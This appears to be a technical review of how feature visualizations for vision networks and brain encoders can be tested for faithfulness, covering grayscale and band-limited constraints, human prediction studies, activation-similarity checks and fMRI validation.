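Grayscale removes patterns that depend on colour contrast, and there is some evidence that optimisers exploit these. *FoCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) optimised colour images so that each would match many captions at once according to CLIP. Converting the finished images to grayscale sharply lowered their scores. Scores for ordinary images fell much less, and a detector using this difference identified optimised images with 91% accuracy.

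But these searches could use colour from the start. A search limited to grayscale can use brightness patterns instead, and those were enough to fool the classifiers that Pestana and colleagues attacked. The drop in Chen and colleagues' scores shows how much their images relied on colour, and a search run in grayscale from the start would probably lose less.

None of these attacks combined grayscale with a frequency limit. The two constraints together might remove more of an adversarial pattern than either does alone, but the attack literature doesn't show how much more.

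### How much does the limit remove?

V-JEPA 2, the encoder Bladon and Bent used, cuts each 256×256 frame into 256 patches, each 16 pixels wide. By a rough count, the optimiser controls 768 numbers per patch in a full-resolution colour image, but an average of only 16 on the grayscale 64×64 grid. It can no longer produce most of the patterns that the network's first layer could tell apart, including nearly all those that repeat within fewer than 8 pixels. But it could still use a smooth version of a pattern that repeats once per patch, because such a pattern has only 16 cycles across the image, half the grid's limit of 32.

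A 32-cycle limit thus removes adversarial solutions that need fine detail, which the CLIP results suggest an optimiser would otherwise find first. It doesn't remove coarse solutions, which the attacks on ResNet-50 found below 16 cycles. If the optimiser finds one of those, the limit has only made the adversarial pattern smoother. Bladon and Bent describe their optimised face, which far outscored a photograph, as an adversarial super-stimulus.

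Smooth adversarial patterns probably don't explain everything in the face images, since every random start produced facial features and nothing in the constraints favours faces. The straight lines in the place-area images might reflect a real preference, or they might be a coarse pattern that happens to activate the encoder. The absence of fine texture doesn't show which.

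## How can one test whether a constrained image shows what the unit responds to?

A clean image that strongly activates a unit might show what the unit really responds to, or it might be a smooth adversarial pattern. Researchers need evidence beyond the image and its activation to tell which. Most available tests check whether the image predicts something else, such as the unit's responses to photographs or the response of a real brain.

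### Can people use the image to predict responses?

If an image shows what a unit responds to, someone who has seen it should be able to guess which of two new photographs activates the unit more. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on channels of the image classifier Inception-V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw some reference images that activated a channel strongly and others that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two photographs activated the channel more, one from near the top of the channel's activation range and one from near the bottom. The reference images were either optimised images or photographs.

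In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs, and they were almost four seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than lay people.

Photographs may have had an advantage because the questions were also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mostly want to explain how units behave on natural images, so testing with natural images is right.

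Choosing between two extreme photographs is fairly easy. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task. They made two copies of one photograph and covered a different square of each. Covering one square lowered the unit's activation as much as possible, and covering the other lowered it as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. Each of five groups of 50 people saw a different kind of reference image, or none.

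| Task | No references | Optimised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, first experiment | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Two photographs, second experiment | not given | 72% | 91% |
| One photograph with different parts covered | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

The second row is for people who saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating images.

If people either know the answer or guess at random, 60% accuracy means they knew it on 20% of trials, and 67% means they knew it on 34%. Optimised images helped on the covering task, but no more than photographs did, and a mixture of the two was no better. Choosing the copy that hid less of the main object gave 63% accuracy without any reference images.

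Both studies used images made with the weighted Fourier method and random transformations. No group saw images from an unconstrained search, a band-limited search or a grayscale search, so the results don't show how much any constraint contributes. Fel and colleagues' study of MACO comes closer to showing this because it compared two ways of restricting the image.

Tests with people also measure how useful an image is, which can differ from how faithful it is. If a unit responds to a fine pattern that people can't recognise, an accurate picture of that pattern won't help them. Features also occur together, so people can benefit from a picture that shows the wrong one. Someone who has seen an optimised image of a dog's eye will probably choose the photograph with a dog in it, and be right even if the unit responds to noses.

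A researcher can run a similar test without participants. The straight lines in Bladon and Bent's place-area images suggest that the encoder's place area responds to straight lines. To check this, one could give the encoder photographs of objects with many straight lines and photographs of places with few. If only the photographs of places produce a strong response, the lines in the images are misleading about what the place area responds to.

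### Images that match the statistics of photographs

*VITAL* describes a method that searches for an image whose activations inside the network have the same distribution as those of real photographs, instead of maximising activation. For a class, the references are 50 random photographs of that class, and for a hidden neuron, they are the photograph patches that activate it most.

For each channel in several layers, the computer sorts the reference activations from smallest to largest and averages them rank by rank across the photographs. It then pushes the smallest activation of the new image towards the smallest average, the second smallest towards the second, and so on.

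For example, a channel might have four positions with reference averages of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. An image with activations of 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4 then has targets of 0.1, 0.8, 0 and 0.3. Each activation is off by 0.1, so the mean squared error is 0.01. An image that repeats a strong pattern might have an activation of 0.9 at all four positions, which gives an error of 0.455. The method therefore discourages the repetition that MACO allows.

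Matching an image to reference patches can also copy things that the unit ignores. If a neuron responds to animals' ears and most of the reference patches contain grass, the matched image will contain grass too. To prevent this, the method weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the neuron's response. For a mushroom class, this weighting removed the stem and left mainly the cap and the colour of the spore print. *VITAL* describes this as a trade-off between making the picture easy for people to interpret and keeping it faithful to the network's reasoning.

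In the main user study, 58 people rated how well images fitted a class name, rated how well images of hidden neurons fitted photographs that strongly activate those neurons, and described images in their own words. VITAL's images did best on all three tasks. But people can recognise a class in an image without knowing what the network uses to detect it. The hidden-neuron task also favours VITAL, because the method builds its images to match strongly activating photographs.

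A smaller study with 42 people followed Zimmermann and colleagues' protocol, using four class units and nine hidden units of a ResNet-50.

| Method | Correct, class units | Correct, hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Fourier | 90.5% | 87.3% |

These percentages could come from as few as 42 answers per method for the class units, in which case VITAL and MACO would differ by three answers. The reported scores also don't include people who saw photographs or people who saw no references. Without those comparisons, we can't tell how much of the 87% to 100% accuracy came from the images and how much from easy questions.

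### Does the network process the image like a photograph?

A network might give a photograph of a cat and an optimised "cat" image the same high score for different reasons. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) checked this for Inception-V1 in *Don't trust your eyes*. They chose ten classes at random and made ten optimised images for each with the method from *Feature Visualization*. They then measured how well each image's activations in every layer correlated with those for photographs of its class.

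They put the result on a scale where 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. If these similarities were 0.30 and 0.20, an optimised image with a similarity of 0.21 would score 0.1.

In roughly the first two thirds of the network, the optimised images scored near zero. Their activations resembled those for photographs of the same class about as much as activations for a photograph of a cat resemble those for a photograph of an aeroplane. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes natural images.

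I think that conclusion is somewhat too strong. The correlation compares activations position by position, so an image with a cat's face in an unusual place, or with five faces, could score low even if it contained the right features. An optimised image may also leave out the background and anything else in a photograph that doesn't affect the unit. Still, the result is hard to dismiss for the middle layers, where units respond to textures and parts of objects that a good cat image should contain.

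Geirhos and colleagues recommend this check for new visualisation methods, and a researcher could easily apply it to grayscale or band-limited images. A fair comparison would use photographs that have lost their colour or fine detail in the same way. Otherwise, activations in the early layers would differ simply because the image is grey. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that passing the check would not prove that an image is faithful.

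### Why no constraint on the image is enough

Geirhos and colleagues also altered networks so that the optimised images had nothing to do with the units' normal behaviour. Let F be a unit that responds to feathers and D one that responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of an optimisation. They then combined the three into a new unit:

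A = max(0, F − k(1 − E)) + max(0, D − kE)

Here k is a very large number. For a photograph, E = 1, so the second term is zero and A equals F. For an optimised image, E = 0, so the first term is zero and A equals D. The new unit responds to feathers in photographs, but gradient ascent produces a doughnut. Replacing D with a fixed template made gradient ascent produce the *Mona Lisa*. Altering every unit in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

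Limiting resolution or removing colour would not stop someone from building a circuit that detects visualisations and makes a unit respond to them differently from photographs. A classifier could easily learn to tell a grayscale image with no fine detail from a colour photograph. However, the circuit's builder has to know the visualisation method in advance. A classifier trained on one kind of optimised image might not recognise another, so a researcher who tried several different constraints might detect the circuit.

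Ordinary networks don't contain a circuit designed to deceive anyone. But there is a more general problem, which is that knowing where a function is highest says little about its other values. Suppose an activation depends on one number x between 0 and 1, and compare

f(x) = x¹⁰⁰ and g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰⁰

The functions f and g both rise steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so a perfect search would find the same best and worst images for both. But at x = 0.5, f is almost 0 and g is almost 1. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks in general, knowing the highest and lowest points cannot guarantee a better prediction than always guessing the middle of the range.

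This proof describes the worst case. People in Borowski and colleagues' experiments predicted responses far better than chance, so real units are often more predictable than in the worst case, but a researcher has to check this for new units. Constraining the image only changes which maximum the search finds. It adds no information about how the unit responds to images far from that maximum.

### Tests on real brains

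An image optimised with a brain encoder may exploit a quirk of the encoder. Showing the image to people in a scanner can rule this out. Shinkle and Lescroart ran this test and found that most of the targeted regions responded more strongly to images made for them than to images made for other regions.

They also checked their images against known anatomy. They optimised images for single voxels, the small blocks of tissue that fMRI measures, in the visual area V2. Each V2 voxel responds to a particular part of the field of view. Images for voxels in the upper part of V2 in the left hemisphere had high-contrast patches at the lower right, and images for voxels in the lower part of V2 in the right hemisphere had them at the upper left. Both positions match the parts of the field of view to which those voxels are known to respond. Fourier coefficients don't favour any corner of the image, so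 the positions must have come from the encoder.

The scanner results show that the images activate their target brain areas, but not which parts of the images matter. An image for the face area might activate it through the eyes, the overall shape or a pattern nobody noticed. Scanning people while they viewed versions with one of these removed would help identify which matters. The study also compared optimised images with each other, all from the same kind of search, so it can't show what the Fourier method contributed.

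Closed-loop experiments, such as Walker and colleagues' study of mice, are more precise because researchers show the optimised images to the same neurons whose responses they used to train the model. Shinkle and Lescroart also cite a 2019 experiment in which Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used optimised images to drive neurons in area V4 of macaques. One could test a constraint by showing colour and grayscale versions of an optimised image to the same neurons.

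The evidence for TRIBE v2 is less direct. In Nasirzadeh Orang and While's chart comparison, it correctly predicted whether bubble charts or 3D surface charts would produce the stronger response in 11 of 14 clusters of brain activity.

Guessing each of the 14 by coin toss would do this well about 3% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because all the results within each experiment came from the same charts, so the clusters aren't independent. Always choosing the surface chart would have been right for 8 of the 14. The comparison tested only the direction of each difference, not its size. People in the original study were answering questions about the charts, while the encoder received only the pictures, which may explain some of the mismatches.

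The result gives some reason to trust the encoder on still, artificial pictures. But these pictures were ordinary charts, whereas gradient ascent produces images with unusually high predictions, where the encoder's errors are likely to be largest, so an encoder could match all 14 clusters and still be easy to exploit.

### Filter the image and measure again

A test that needs much less computation is to remove part of a finished image and measure the activation again. Bladon and Bent's colour image for the face area, with its broad tint and fine textured overlay, scored almost the same as the image from the grayscale search. It would help to explain why if the colour image were tested once with all its colour removed and once with only the colour blurred and the brightness unchanged, which removes fine coloured texture but keeps the tint.

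| What raises the activation | After removing all colour | After blurring only the colour |
|---|---|---|
| Fine coloured texture | Falls | Falls |
| The broad tint | Falls | Barely changes |
| Neither | Barely changes | Barely changes |

The blur would have to be strong, because the overlay is mostly waves below the search's limit of 32 cycles per image width.

Blurring would also lower the activation of a unit that really responds to fine stripes, so a fall in activation does not prove that a pattern is adversarial. One should therefore apply the same filter to the photographs that activate the unit most. If blurring lowers the activation of an optimised image from 10 to 4 but that of the photographs only from 6 to 5.5, fine detail matters far more in the optimised image than in natural ones, as we would expect from adversarial texture. If the photographs lose just as much activation, the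 unit probably responds to fine detail, and a band limit would hide this.

Chen and colleagues ran a version of this test by converting both ordinary images and images optimised for CLIP to grayscale. For Bladon and Bent's face image, the published comparison is between separate colour and grayscale searches, so it can't show what the overlay contributed to the colour image.

Filtering can't expose a smooth adversarial pattern, because any blur strong enough to remove it would probably remove the face as well.

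### Show the image to another model

A second model can help test smooth patterns, because an independently trained network should respond less to an image that depends on a quirk of the first. Fel and colleagues used six classifiers for this check, and Wybitul and colleagues used GPT-5. *VITAL* reports how often CLIP identified the intended class of images made from five other networks.

| Network that produced the images | Real photographs | VITAL | MACO | Fourier |
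|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.1% | 66.6% | 12.9% | 6.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 65.7% | 63.5% | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 70.6% | 58.7% | 9.3% | 4.9% |
| ViT-L-16 | 64.8% | 68.2% | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| ViT-L-32 | 65.8% | 56.0% | 17.5% | 10.3% |

According to *VITAL*, the Fourier images used the same cropping, noise and other settings as MACO but without the fixed magnitudes. This is close to the comparison missing from MACO's original tests. Fixing the magnitudes raised CLIP's accuracy on every network, by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.6, but the accuracy remained low.

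MACO did much worse in VITAL's comparison than in Fel and colleagues' tests, where other classifiers recognised most of its images. In VITAL's comparison, even the network that had produced the MACO images assigned only 9% to 66% of them to the right class. The networks and settings differed, so the low scores may partly reflect how the VITAL team ran MACO.

The VITAL images from ViT-L-16 scored higher than real photographs. This suggests that the test gives higher scores to typical pictures of a class, whether or not they show what the first network uses. Another experiment supports this. Adding 20 photographs of other things to the 50 references for each class reduced CLIP's accuracy on the ResNet-50 images from 66.6% to 47.3%, but the ResNet-50 still assigned 99.9% of them to the intended class. So a network's own score may stay the same while its images become much harder for another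 model to recognise.

For a brain region, the second model should be another encoder. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, steered a diffusion model using CLIP's descriptions of images, then scored the results with an encoder built on a different network, DINO. The predicted response of the face area rose by 0.89 when they tried to increase it and fell by 0.58 when they tried to decrease it. They also scored images with a predictor fitted to a different person, which guards against quirks in one person's data but not against errors that both predictors share.

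Shinkle and Lescroart's encoder would be a good second model for testing Bladon and Bent's images, because it is built on an image classifier, while TRIBE v2 uses a network trained on video. If it also predicted a strong response in the place area to the images of straight lines, the result would be less likely to be a quirk of TRIBE v2. The images could still be adversarial, since adversarial patterns sometimes work on several networks. For a hidden neuron, a different result in the second network is also hard to interpret, because that network may have no equivalent neuron.

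### Repeat across units at matched activation

Constraints also change how high the activation gets, which can make comparisons misleading. If a grayscale image looks cleaner but has a lower activation, the colour search might have produced an equally clean image had it stopped earlier. A researcher could instead choose a target for each unit, such as the activation of its hundredth-best photograph, and stop both searches when they reach it. The researcher could then compare the two images using human judges, other models and Geirhos and colleagues' similarity check. If the constrained search never reached the target, the shortfall would directly measure how much the constraint limits activation.

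*VITAL* compares images on 90 hidden neurons, enough to keep a few unusual ones from dominating the result, but it didn't match activations. On average, VITAL's images activated the neurons slightly more than the 50 best photographs did, while the MACO and Fourier images activated them less than the photographs did. This is surprising for methods designed to maximise activation, and it conflicts with Geirhos and colleagues' finding that optimised images usually activate units far more than photographs do. Differences in settings may explain the conflict. Matching activations would at least prevent a poorly tuned search from making its parameterisation look worse than it is.

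Testing more units would also show whether an improvement was luck. If grayscale made no difference to how well a second encoder recognised a region's image, the result for each region would be like a coin toss. Grayscale would then do better in all seven of Bladon and Bent's regions only once in 128 tries, but it would do better in a single region, such as the face area, half the time.
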